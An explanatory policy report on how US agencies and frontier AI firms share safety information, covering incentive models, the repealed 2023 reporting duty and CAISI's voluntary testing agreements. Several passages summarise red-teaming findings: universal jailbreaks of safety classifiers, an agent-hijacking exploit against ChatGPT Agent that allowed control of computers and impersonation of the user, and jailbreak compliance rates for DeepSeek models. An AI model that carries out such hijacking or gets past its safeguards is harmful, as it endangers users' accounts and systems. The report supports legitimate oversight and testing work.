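# Information sharing between US government agencies and AI firms, and the incentives to cooperate

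## What agencies and AI firms need from each other, and why each holds back

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies test these models, watch how customers use them, and are usually the first to learn that a model can do something dangerous or that its safeguards (the training and filters meant to stop it from helping with dangerous tasks) have failed. US government agencies track foreign hackers and weapons programs, buy AI systems, and can investigate or punish the companies. The companies and agencies could use each other's information, but both have reasons to withhold what they know.

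### What each side knows

Developers know what data went into training, what safety problems came up and how a model scored on internal evaluations. Much of this never reaches policymakers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Firms also run the services through which people use the models, so they see misuse as it happens, while agencies have no ordinary way to see these conversations. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had shut down several apparent efforts by scientists to use its model Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

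The gap is widest for models that a company uses in-house. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines these as models that do a laboratory's own sensitive work: AI research, generating training data and evaluating other models. It notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model widely inside the company during the later stages of its development. Regulators can learn about a product on the market from users' complaints, researchers' tests and competitors' analysis, but they have none of these sources for an internal system. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators cannot find out on their own that such a system exists, let alone what it can do.

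Government agencies know things that AI firms can't easily learn on their own. A firm that notices a cluster of odd accounts may not be able to tell whether a student or a foreign intelligence service is behind them, but an agency that has followed the same people for years might. People with security clearances are needed to judge whether a model's answer about weapons design would really help a bomb-maker. An agency that tests models from several firms can also notice that one attack works on all of them, which no single firm is in a position to see.

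Some evidence suggests that pooling these things helps. Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in the US and Britain access to unreleased versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. According to Charnock and colleagues, the testers found several ways around the filters, including universal jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards on almost any subject), and the firms used the findings to strengthen them. The accounts come from the two companies, which had a strong incentive to publicize a success, but the repairs were specific.

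### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use "information sharing" to mean anything a company tells the government. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum tries to distinguish the different things the term covers. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

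Information sharing, in the Forum's usage, is ongoing and runs in several directions. A company might brief an agency on an unexpected capability, or on early results from attacking its own model, even though no law requires it and nothing has gone wrong. In incident reporting, information goes only from the firm to a designated authority. The firm gives formal notice that a defined harmful or dangerous event has happened, usually because a law or an order requires it. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it. The developer's own engineers and lawyers do most of this work, and agencies join in serious cases. A good system for receiving reports doesn't ensure that an authority has people able to act on them.

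The Forum worries that companies will share less if joining a sharing arrangement exposes them to new reporting duties. Its members would be subject to those duties, so they benefit from the narrow definitions of a reportable incident that the brief favors. But people with no stake in AI raised the same underlying concern before the Forum existed, as discussed below.

The distinction is hardest to apply to near misses. The Forum would leave most of them to voluntary sharing, arguing that broad mandates bury serious reports under trivial ones. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, argues instead that the government will have to require some disclosure, because developers are unlikely to volunteer near misses that could hurt their reputations, even with encouragement. The study also notes that a federal plan for a dedicated AI information-sharing center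 appears to have stalled.

In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Under its use restriction, recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes. The government is not a party, and a year after the signing the Forum was still exploring how to bring it in. It makes sense that these fierce competitors reached terms with each other before they did with Washington, because a rival can exploit a firm's weakness but, unlike the government, cannot fine the firm for it.

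### What a firm risks by talking

Enforcement is the most obvious risk for a company that tells an agency about a failure. The company has given the agency evidence, and the official who receives it may have a duty to act on it or may pass it to a colleague who does. Private lawsuits are the next most obvious risk, because a written report shows when the company knew of a problem, and lawyers for anyone harmed later will want to see it.

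Firms also worry that the information they share could reach rivals. Charnock and colleagues point out that figures on how a firm divides its computing power between internal and public models would reveal its research strategy, and could alert competitors to a new training run well before the model's release. Details of safeguards could also help attackers evade them. Giving such material to an agency in confidence does not guarantee that it stays secret, because anyone may request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. The act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but the agency has to judge whether a document qualifies, and a requester can challenge a refusal in court.

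The government is also a customer. An official who learns of a flaw may delay a purchase or even designate the firm a supply-chain risk, which lets a department exclude the firm's products from its contracts.

Charnock and colleagues think that firms can manage most of these risks by publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators and trusted outsiders through secure channels. This addresses firms' fear of rivals and attackers, but not their fear of regulators. Charnock and colleagues concede that a secure channel cannot remove the risk that its recipients will find a company's practices alarming. Firms' public promises reflect this unease. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks for its commitment to share information with peers and governments, which was only to "aim to share" relevant facts with the authorities once a model posed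 an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

### What an agency risks by talking

Officials are not allowed to share classified intelligence with people who lack clearances, and even a vague warning can reveal how the government got its information. An agency that warns one company about an attack but not its competitors also gives that company a commercial advantage, and the competitors will object. If officials regularly meet the same executives in private, critics will suspect regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees.

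Thin staffing makes all of this worse. The US testing office is a small division of the Commerce Department. It was formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets about $10 million a year, while its British counterpart has roughly £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it*, a commentary from October 2026, called for rebuilding federal expertise immediately. The shortage matters more because the industry moves quickly. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, said in KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry to police itself*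 that model generations are weeks apart. If an agency cannot assess a report on a model before that model is replaced, it gains little from the report and has little help to offer in return.

Both sides also remember earlier disputes. In June 2013 journalists began to publish documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which revealed PRISM, a program under which the NSA used legal orders to obtain users' communications from Google, Microsoft, Apple and other companies. Later that year the Washington Post reported, from the same documents, that the NSA and its British counterpart were also copying data from the private links between Google's and Yahoo's data centers abroad. Both companies moved to encrypt those links. In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the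 attackers in the San Bernardino shooting. Apple refused, arguing that such a tool would endanger every iPhone. The Justice Department dropped the case in March, after an outside party opened the phone. The FBI never told Apple how this was done, explaining that it had not bought the rights to the technical details. Companies learned from these disputes that an agency might secretly take data it could also request by law, and might know of a flaw in a product without telling the maker.

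### A model of the firm's choice

To see how these fears interact, suppose a firm has discovered a hazard in one of its models and must decide whether to report it. If it reports the hazard, it gets government help worth H, but there is a chance q that it is punished, which costs it C in fines, lawsuits and lost contracts. If it stays silent, there is a chance d that someone finds out anyway, and it then loses D for having concealed the hazard.

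Reporting is then worth H − qC to the firm, and silence is worth −dD. The firm reports if the first is larger, which is the same as

H + dD > qC.

The numbers below are illustrative, not measured. Suppose H = 2, C = 100, q = 0.3, d = 0.1 and D = 150.

| Case | H + dD | qC | The firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 2 + 15 = 17 | 30 | stays silent |
| Chance of punishment q falls to 0.15 | 17 | 15 | reports |
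| Chance of discovery d rises to 0.2 | 2 + 30 = 32 | 30 | reports |
| Government help H doubles to 4 | 4 + 15 = 19 | 30 | stays silent |
| q falls to 0.15, but d is only 0.02 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 15 | stays silent |

Help alone would change the firm's decision only if H rose from 2 to more than 15, so a better-staffed agency would not bring in reports unless something else changed too. The last row matters more for AI. Halving the chance of punishment is enough when a firm that stays silent runs some risk of discovery, but falls far short when that risk is almost zero. The risk is that low for internal deployments, which outsiders cannot see, and for most near misses. This calculation supports the pessimists about voluntary reporting for those two kinds of information. The Forum's faith in voluntary sharing is easier to defend for a flaw in a public product, which outside researchers may soon find.

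### The agency's side, and promises that hold

The firm's q is a guess about how officials will behave, and officials have a temptation of their own. Punishing a company that has just confessed is quick, cheap and popular. Call the immediate gain G. The price is that companies stop confessing, which costs the agency reports worth R in every later period. A factor δ (delta), between 0 and 1, expresses how much a payoff one period ahead counts today. The lost reports then add up to δR + δ²R + δ³R and so on, which sums to δR/(1 − δ). Restraint pays only if

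δR/(1 − δ) > G.

With R = 5 and G = 30, again for illustration, an agency with δ = 0.9 does not punish, because the future loss of 45 exceeds the gain of 30. At δ = 0.8 the future loss is only 20, so the agency punishes. It punishes whenever δ is below G/(G + R), which is about 0.86 here.

δ depends on both the official's patience and the chance that the official will still be in office to receive the reports. Later reports would go to a successor, who has no say in the decision. If an official discounts next year by 5 percent and has a 5 percent chance of leaving within the year, δ is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and restraint is the better choice. If the chance of leaving is 10 percent, δ drops to 0.855, just under the tipping point. An official who expects to stay about two years has a roughly even chance of leaving in any given year, so R would have to be worth more than G for restraint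 to be the better choice.

Turnover at the testing center has been much faster than that. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a summary of the same Associated Press reporting, adds that one director lasted days and the next a few months. PBS News' version, *AP sources* (2026), says the center's staff were by then also reporting informally to a White House office. A company deciding whether to confide in the center therefore has to guess the intentions of people it has not met, including some at the White House.

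The missing element is what economists and political scientists call a credible commitment, a promise that the other side can believe because breaking it would be impossible or would leave the promiser worse off. A firm that can do the calculation will not believe a promise of leniency from an official with δ = 0.8, even if the official is sincere. Taking the decision away from the official can help. For example, a statute could create a safe harbor, which protects someone who discloses information from specified legal consequences, or reports could go to a body that has no power to punish.

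Confidentiality makes a single disclosure safer, but it also weakens the agency's commitment by making its good behavior harder for everyone else to observe. The loss R is large only if many companies learn that the agency has punished a discloser. Under the federal testing framework that the White House finalized in August 2026, neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or even say who took part, CBS News reported. If five companies make up the whole of R and only the punished one learns of the betrayal, R falls from 5 to 1, and even at δ = 0.9 the agency weighs a loss of 9 against a gain of 30.

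### What research on enforcement adds

The two inequalities resemble a simpler version of a model from environmental regulation. In *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, Scholz (1984) described an "enforcement dilemma" in which a firm can comply in good faith or evade the rules, and an agency can enforce them flexibly or strictly. In his example, based partly on two California pollution cases, cooperation by both sides costs the firm $2 million a year and removes 100 tons of pollution, while a legal battle costs it $3 million and removes only 75 tons. But each side does better still by taking advantage of the other's cooperation. A firm that evades a flexible agency pays only $1 million, and an agency that is strict with a cooperative firm gets 125 tons removed while the firm pays $4 million. In a single encounter, each side therefore expects the other not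 to cooperate, and they end up in court.

Repeated interaction changes this. Scholz had the agency play tit for tat, cooperating with every firm that complied last time and cracking down on every firm that did not. With his numbers, a firm does best by cooperating if its discount parameter is above 0.5, and he put a typical corporation's at about 0.8. Like δ above, his parameter is the product of ordinary discounting and the perceived chance of another round. He described the successful agency as both vengeful and forgiving. In the reporting inequality, forgiveness toward firms that come forward keeps qC low and vengeance toward firms that conceal keeps dD high, so an agency that is lenient with every firm achieves only the first.

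Scholz also expected firms to share newly discovered problems more readily with agencies likely to help solve them than with agencies likely to respond with a simple rule enforced to the letter. The Forum makes the same argument four decades later, but it has a stake in the answer. The conditions Scholz lists as breaking cooperation are worrying in the present case. Agencies under public pressure after a catastrophe tend to crack down on all firms, whatever their record. In the terms used here, G jumps, and at G = 60 even the patient agency with δ = 0.9 stops cooperating. Changes in political leadership alter the payoffs, and cooperation can end before a change happens if firms expect it. Uncertainty about what a firm is doing has the same effect as a longer wait between rounds. In his example, doubling the wait cuts the discount parameter from 0.8 to 0.64.

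*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) questions tit for tat's assumptions about firms. Braithwaite concluded from interviews and observation in coal mining, drug manufacturing and nursing homes that executives sometimes obey costly rules even when the chance of a penalty is close to zero, because they think it right or simply because it is the law. The book argues that such people stop cooperating when they are treated as cheats, so regulators should try persuasion first while making clear that they can impose increasingly harsh sanctions. If this is right, punishing a discloser does more harm than the number of lost reports suggests, because it also makes willing partners grudging. It is unclear how closely AI laboratories resemble the industries Braithwaite studied, but it is easy to imagine a safety researcher who wants to tell the government about a hazard and has to get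 past the company's lawyers.

Ayres and Braithwaite's *Tripartism* (1991) also points out that the repeated dealing that builds trust between officials and firms makes capture and corruption possible. The usual protection is to rotate staff, but the paper's abstract acknowledges that rotation inhibits cooperation too; in the model, it lowers δ. Ayres and Braithwaite propose admitting a public interest group as a third party, with access to everything the regulator sees, a seat in the negotiations and the right to sue. This would raise d and provide a check on the agency. With frontier models, it would also give another party access to trade secrets and perhaps classified material.

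Tit for tat does not work for every agency that tries it. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) hypothesizes that success depends on whether the regulator has built the institutional capacity to keep the law in line with what the people it regulates think is right. A small office without a permanent head would struggle to build that capacity.

A firm deciding whether to report also has to consider its competitors. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) examines when an AI developer would invest in safety in the expectation that others would too. It identifies five conditions that favor such cooperation: trust that others will cooperate, a large shared gain if everyone does, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small gain for one that exploits the rest, and a large shared loss if nobody cooperates. The third condition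 applies directly to reporting. If several firms' models share a hazard and only one firm reports it, that firm alone faces questions and perhaps a delayed release, while its rivals ship. Its C is higher because the others are silent, and would fall if they all reported together. Askell and colleagues add that visible cooperation encourages more cooperation, and that one visible breach can start a decline in trust.

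### What the model leaves out

Real firms have more than two options. They can report late, report vaguely, or report only what makes them look good, and an agency may take months to notice. Askell and colleagues list the two-option simplification among the limits of their analysis, along with the assumption that companies always know what they are doing. A firm that has never tested for a dangerous capability has no results to report or conceal, and a high D may even discourage it from testing.

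The firm's inequality includes harm to the public only so far as that harm raises the cost of being caught. It treats a hazard that could kill thousands the same as one that could merely embarrass the company if d, D, q and C are the same for both. Some companies seem to want more reporting than the inequality predicts. According to Mint, OpenAI said in September 2026 that it wanted to report incidents of model misbehavior to the federal government and would propose a mechanism for doing so. The motive may be conscience, the hope of shaping rules that are coming anyway, or the wish to see competitors under the same duty, but the inequality doesn't distinguish between these.

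The agency's inequality assumes that a company never shares information again once the agency breaks its word. If firms resume sharing after the agency has behaved well for a year or two, as in tit for tat, the agency loses less by breaking its word and has more reason to do so.

The largest omission is probably that the government is not a single player. A promise of restraint from the Commerce Department does not bind the Pentagon, the Justice Department, a congressional committee or the attorney general of California, any of which may learn what the company said. The firm's q is the chance that at least one of these bodies punishes the disclosure. If five bodies are each lenient, with an independent 7 percent chance of punishing it, the combined chance is still about 30 percent, the level at which the firm in the example keeps quiet.

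## The 2023 duty to report to the Commerce Department, and its repeal

For about a year, federal law limited AI firms' choice about what to tell the government. One section of Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from the developers of very large models. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

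### What companies had to report

The reporting section covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are good at tasks posing a serious security risk, or could easily be modified to be. The order's examples of such tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception (Federal Register, 2023). A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

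Nobody can measure these abilities before a model exists, so the order used computing power as a stand-in until Commerce set its own technical conditions. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second had to report the clusters' location and computing power. A cluster at that threshold would need 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days, to complete a reportable training run at its theoretical top speed, and about a month at 40 percent of that speed. The cluster reports therefore gave Commerce a rough check on developers, because it would have reason to question a company that reported a huge cluster but no training plans.

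Developers had to describe their current and planned training runs and how they protected those runs from sophisticated attackers. They had to report who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and how they guarded the weights against theft. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and any measures taken in response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of Commerce, was to write guidance on these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of whatever tests they had run related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing events and a model's ability to copy itself.

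The duty began when a company planned to train a model, so it covered even internal models, which firms have the least reason to report voluntarily. But the interim rule covered only tests that a company had conducted, so a developer that had never tested whether its model could help make a pathogen had no result to report.

The order gave Commerce no power to block a release, though Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, made the policy sound stricter. He told Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, that the government wanted to know systems were safe before their release and that companies had to "meet that bar". Boak reported that companies had committed to a set of categories for the safety tests but did not yet have to follow a shared standard, which would have made it hard to compare firms' results.

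### A law on industrial mobilization

Biden had no statute on AI reporting, so the order invoked the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. The act is best known for letting the president require manufacturers to fill government orders first. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) lists many uses outside war, including keeping gas and electricity flowing to California utilities, supplying Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria and easing a shortage of baby formula.

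Biden's order used a milder part of the act. As Lawfare explains, the power to compel production is in Title I, while the reporting duty rested on the information-gathering authority in Title VII. Section 705 of that title lets the president demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls, already used this authority to survey industries about their suppliers, finances and research.

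BIS surveyed AI developers as it had surveyed other industries. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the plan in January 2024, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), and on January 26 BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

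The survey was a single request, but the order called for information "on an ongoing basis", so BIS proposed a permanent rule in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). Every quarter, companies would email the bureau about any activity they planned for the next six months that exceeded the thresholds. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days. The company would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A company whose reportable activity had stopped would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop emailing.

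The questions had to cover the same subjects as the order: training, weights and red-team results. BIS added an open-ended category for anything else relevant to a model's safety and reliability or to national security, and adjusted the thresholds.

| | Executive order, 2023 | Proposed rule, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General model | over 10²⁶ operations | over 10²⁶ operations |
| Biological model | over 10²³ operations | left to a separate survey |
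| Cluster speed | 10²⁰ operations per second | over 10²⁰ operations per second |
| Cluster network | over 100 Gbit/s, in a single data center | over 300 Gbit/s, any number of sites |

This timetable suited information that changed slowly better than urgent information. If a company discovered a dangerous capability on April 16, the day after a quarterly deadline, its next notice would be due on July 15. If BIS replied that day, the company would have until August 14 to answer, 120 days after the discovery. By 2026, the industry was producing new models every few weeks. In the terms used earlier, the rule set up compulsory information sharing rather than incident reporting, because a dangerous event did not by itself trigger a notice.

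The proposal set no penalties of its own, but under Section 705, anyone who willfully fails to provide required information faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training, so any deterrent had to come from the threat of prison and the embarrassment of a prosecution.

Section 705 also bars officials from publishing or disclosing the answers unless the president determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defense. This protected companies from rivals and reporters but did little to protect them from the government, because the proposal contained no use restriction or safe harbor. Thea Kendler, the Commerce official who signed the proposal, had told senators in July 2024 that the bureau's "highly confidential and bespoke surveys" informed its use of export controls, according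 to the Senate Banking Committee's *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls, Investment Security* (2026). So a company would be describing its models' worst behavior to the office that could restrict their export. It would get nothing specific in return, so H in the earlier inequality was zero, and compliance depended entirely on what the company stood to lose if it was caught not reporting.

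### What the companies filed

Companies did file reports, but almost nothing about them is public. *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) says that developers had notified the Commerce Department of red-team results, large computing clusters and plans to train powerful models, but it names no companies and describes no results. In the proposed rule, published seven weeks earlier, the department estimated that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the thresholds and acknowledged that all or virtually all models then in use fell below them. The filings therefore probably dealt largely with models that did not exist yet and with computing clusters.

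Outsiders' requests for records revealed little. *AI disclosures* (Holmes, 2024) is a Freedom of Information Act request for everything that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and others had submitted. The request went to NIST, although BIS had run the survey, and the published correspondence contains a reply but no filings. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which opposed the order, requested records about it in November 2023. It sued in January 2024 because Commerce and NIST had not responded, according to Americans for Prosperity, an affiliated advocacy group. No public document shows whether the companies were candid, or whether any official used what they reported.

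### The objections

Critics mainly complained that Biden had stretched a wartime statute. At a budget hearing in June 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told Raimondo that Congress had meant the act for securing munitions in wartime and that AI developers had nothing to do with the defense supply chain. Raimondo replied that defense now depended on AI, semiconductors, satellites and drones as well as tanks and missiles. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024) called this an evasion, arguing that the act exists to remedy shortages and that nobody claimed AI was in short supply. A group of state attorneys general similarly argued that the act lets a president order production for the military, but not supervise how a technology develops, according to the Utah Attorney General.

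Obernolte's history of the Defense Production Act is too narrow, since the act was also used for baby formula. The point about shortages is better, but it fits the parts of the act that compel or finance production more than it fits section 705, which only authorizes collecting information. The attorneys general had the most serious argument. A one-time survey of an industry is plainly a study, but quarterly questions about safety tests, with no end date, start to look like supervision. BIS answered by tying each question to defense, saying that the military might want to buy these models and needed to know whether they were reliable, and that adversaries might steal them. No court ruled on the matter before Trump revoked the order.

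The complaint about burden was weaker. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) considered quarterly reports unjustified and asked for annual ones. BIS estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. For five companies, it is 1,000 hours each, or about half a working year. Even if BIS was off by a factor of ten, these companies were some of the richest in the world and could have handled the work. Annual reports would also have missed whole generations of models. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the use of computing thresholds. Such thresholds are crude, because better training methods produce the same ability with less computing, but a company can tell in advance whether it will cross one.

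The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) also warned that the rule threatened proprietary information. Section 705 was a fair answer to concerns about deliberate disclosure, but not about theft. A foreign intelligence service would have been very interested in a single office that held every leading developer's training plans and security measures. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to store it. Kendler had said in her testimony that the bureau's core licensing and enforcement systems dated from 2006 and 2008, and had asked Congress for money to modernize and secure them.

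### What officials wanted in 2026

The government remained interested in the information after the repeal. In June 2026 Commerce imposed export controls on two Anthropic models after Amazon reported a jailbreak. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* pointed out that Biden's order had required companies to share results on this kind of weakness, and that by 2026 officials and companies had no agreed threshold for a serious jailbreak. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* argued that Trump had discarded a tool designed to reveal such risks.

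This is only partly right. The duty fell on developers, but Amazon raised the alarm. Under the proposed timetable, Anthropic's next notice would not have been due until July 15, a month after the controls. The old duty would have helped less directly, by giving Commerce two years of test results from several companies, and staff who had read them, when it had to decide whether this jailbreak was unusual. A source told Axios that a shared severity scale might have averted the controls. NIST's red-teaming guidance could have become the basis for one.

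The objection that Biden was setting a precedent had some merit. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to invoke the same act against Anthropic to get wider use of its models. Lawfare thought that the threat probably relied on Title I, which would be a large escalation, and that Biden's order made it harder for the company to argue that the act did not cover AI at all. The reporting burden, a few hundred hours of paperwork a year, now seems small compared with the sudden loss of two products.

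Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, asks companies for early access to some models but leaves participation voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) interpreted Trump's order as an attempt to get information about advanced models without a formal approval process, which also describes the 2023 duty fairly well. One difference is that Biden's officials published the thresholds and the topics of their questions, though the answers were secret. In August 2026 Protect Democracy had to ask Commerce for the text of the new framework (*Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight*, 2026).

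### How long a duty lasts

The survey went out 360 days before Trump revoked Biden's order. The proposed rule never took effect. Comments closed on October 11, 2024, and AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a tracker entry, still listed it as unfinished in November. The revocation, which ended the duty, was item (ggg) in a list of rescissions, according to the US Code note that Counsel Stack reproduces.

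A final rule would have been harder to repeal, because a new administration would normally have had to publish a proposal and take comments first. But the rule would still have depended on the Defense Production Act, whose relevant powers Congress has to keep renewing. When Kendler testified, those powers were due to expire in September 2025, and Congress later extended them for a year.

Companies could anticipate the order's repeal because the Republican platform of July 2024 had promised it. Suppose that an internal reporting system costs 10 to build and saves 4 a year compared with assembling each answer by hand. If the order stays in force for a four-year presidential term, the system saves 16 and is worth building. A company that in October 2024 saw an even chance of repeal in January would expect to save only 8, less than the system costs, and would keep assembling answers by hand.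 Commerce had the same reason not to hire and train people to read the answers.

The confidentiality of what companies had already filed is more secure, because it comes from the statute and survived the repeal. But the president can lift it by deciding that secrecy is contrary to the national defense. A company that described its model's failures to Biden's Commerce Department in 2024 was therefore also relying on the winner of that November's election to keep the information confidential.

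## Voluntary testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The duty to report ended along with Biden's order, but a smaller, voluntary arrangement continued. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in June 2025. Both companies agreed to pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders, here mostly government staff, evaluate a model before its release. In May 2026 the center announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the older ones.

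### What the companies agreed to

Under the 2024 agreements, the institute would get each company's major new models before and after their release, and would suggest safety improvements in consultation with its British counterpart, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and the companies would also study how to measure and reduce risks. The memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, so a company could go back on its agreement to share models without breaking the law.

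In slides from March, NIST (2026) listed two more terms. The center shares its results with the developer in confidence, to improve safeguards and testing methods. Developers also waive their terms of service so that testers can jailbreak the models and look for security flaws. An ordinary customer who tried this could lose their account. The slides mention three memoranda with frontier laboratories, but the government had announced only two by then, so a third company had apparently signed without publicity.

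Developers often give the center models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's May 5, 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. If a model refuses to discuss nerve agents, testers can see that its safeguards work, but they can't measure how much it could teach someone who got past them. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which the center needs when a test question or its correct answer is secret.

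According to MeriTalk, the renegotiated agreements are those with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST said the new versions reflect directives from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 policy program. NIST did not list the changes.

Much of the testing expertise comes from outside the Commerce Department. Since November 2024 the center has chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, whose members jointly develop tests for AI models and stage attacks on them. The first members were from the Defense Department, the NSA, the Department of Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

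The same agencies also learn what the tests find, since one of the taskforce's goals, according to the NIST slides, is to distribute findings to national security agencies for use in their own missions. NIST's public descriptions include no restriction that would stop the Pentagon from letting a bad result influence a contract. If each of ten agencies independently had the 7 percent chance assumed earlier of punishing a disclosure, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52 percent. That overstates the danger, because the National Institutes of Health have no obvious way to punish an AI company. But a company that shares information with the center should assume that the Pentagon will see it too.

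### From early access to a repair

The best-documented evaluation is of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and operates a computer for its user. OpenAI released it in July 2025 and described the testing that September in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

The center's staff used early access to learn how the system was built. They then attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. At first they thought other protections in the product's design made the flaws useless to an attacker. On further analysis, they found a way past those protections by combining the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads while it works.

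The combined attack succeeded about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computers the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The testers, who had used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws, told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

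According to OpenAI, the center found these flaws only after customers had the product, so testing that stopped at release would have missed them. Cooperation was also easy in this case because the repair was quick, the flaws could have seriously damaged the product's reputation if criminals had found them first, and OpenAI chose when to tell the public. In the earlier inequality, H was large and C was small.

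Anthropic shared more. It gave the testers versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully guarded, internal documents about its safeguards, and the scores its classifiers assigned to the testers' attempts, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Anthropic and the testers talked daily at critical times. One jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards rather than fix a single flaw, which took more work than OpenAI's one-day fix. But Anthropic does not separate the American testers' findings from the British ones, so the center's contribution is hard to judge.

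### What the public can see

By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, about two a month since the first agreements. Some were of leading models that were still unreleased. The total covers work before and after release, but NIST did not say how many evaluations fell into each group, which models they covered or what they found. It also did not say whether a company meant to keep any of the unreleased models for its own use.

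When the center's work with OpenAI and Anthropic became public, the companies disclosed most of the information about it. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) has three paragraphs and refers readers to the companies' blog posts for the details.

The center published far more about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on the American models. Under a common jailbreaking technique, that model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The AI Action Plan had directed the center to publish evaluations of Chinese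 models, and Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". The figures may well be right, but a center that publishes mainly on foreign rivals does little to help the public judge the American models that most people use.

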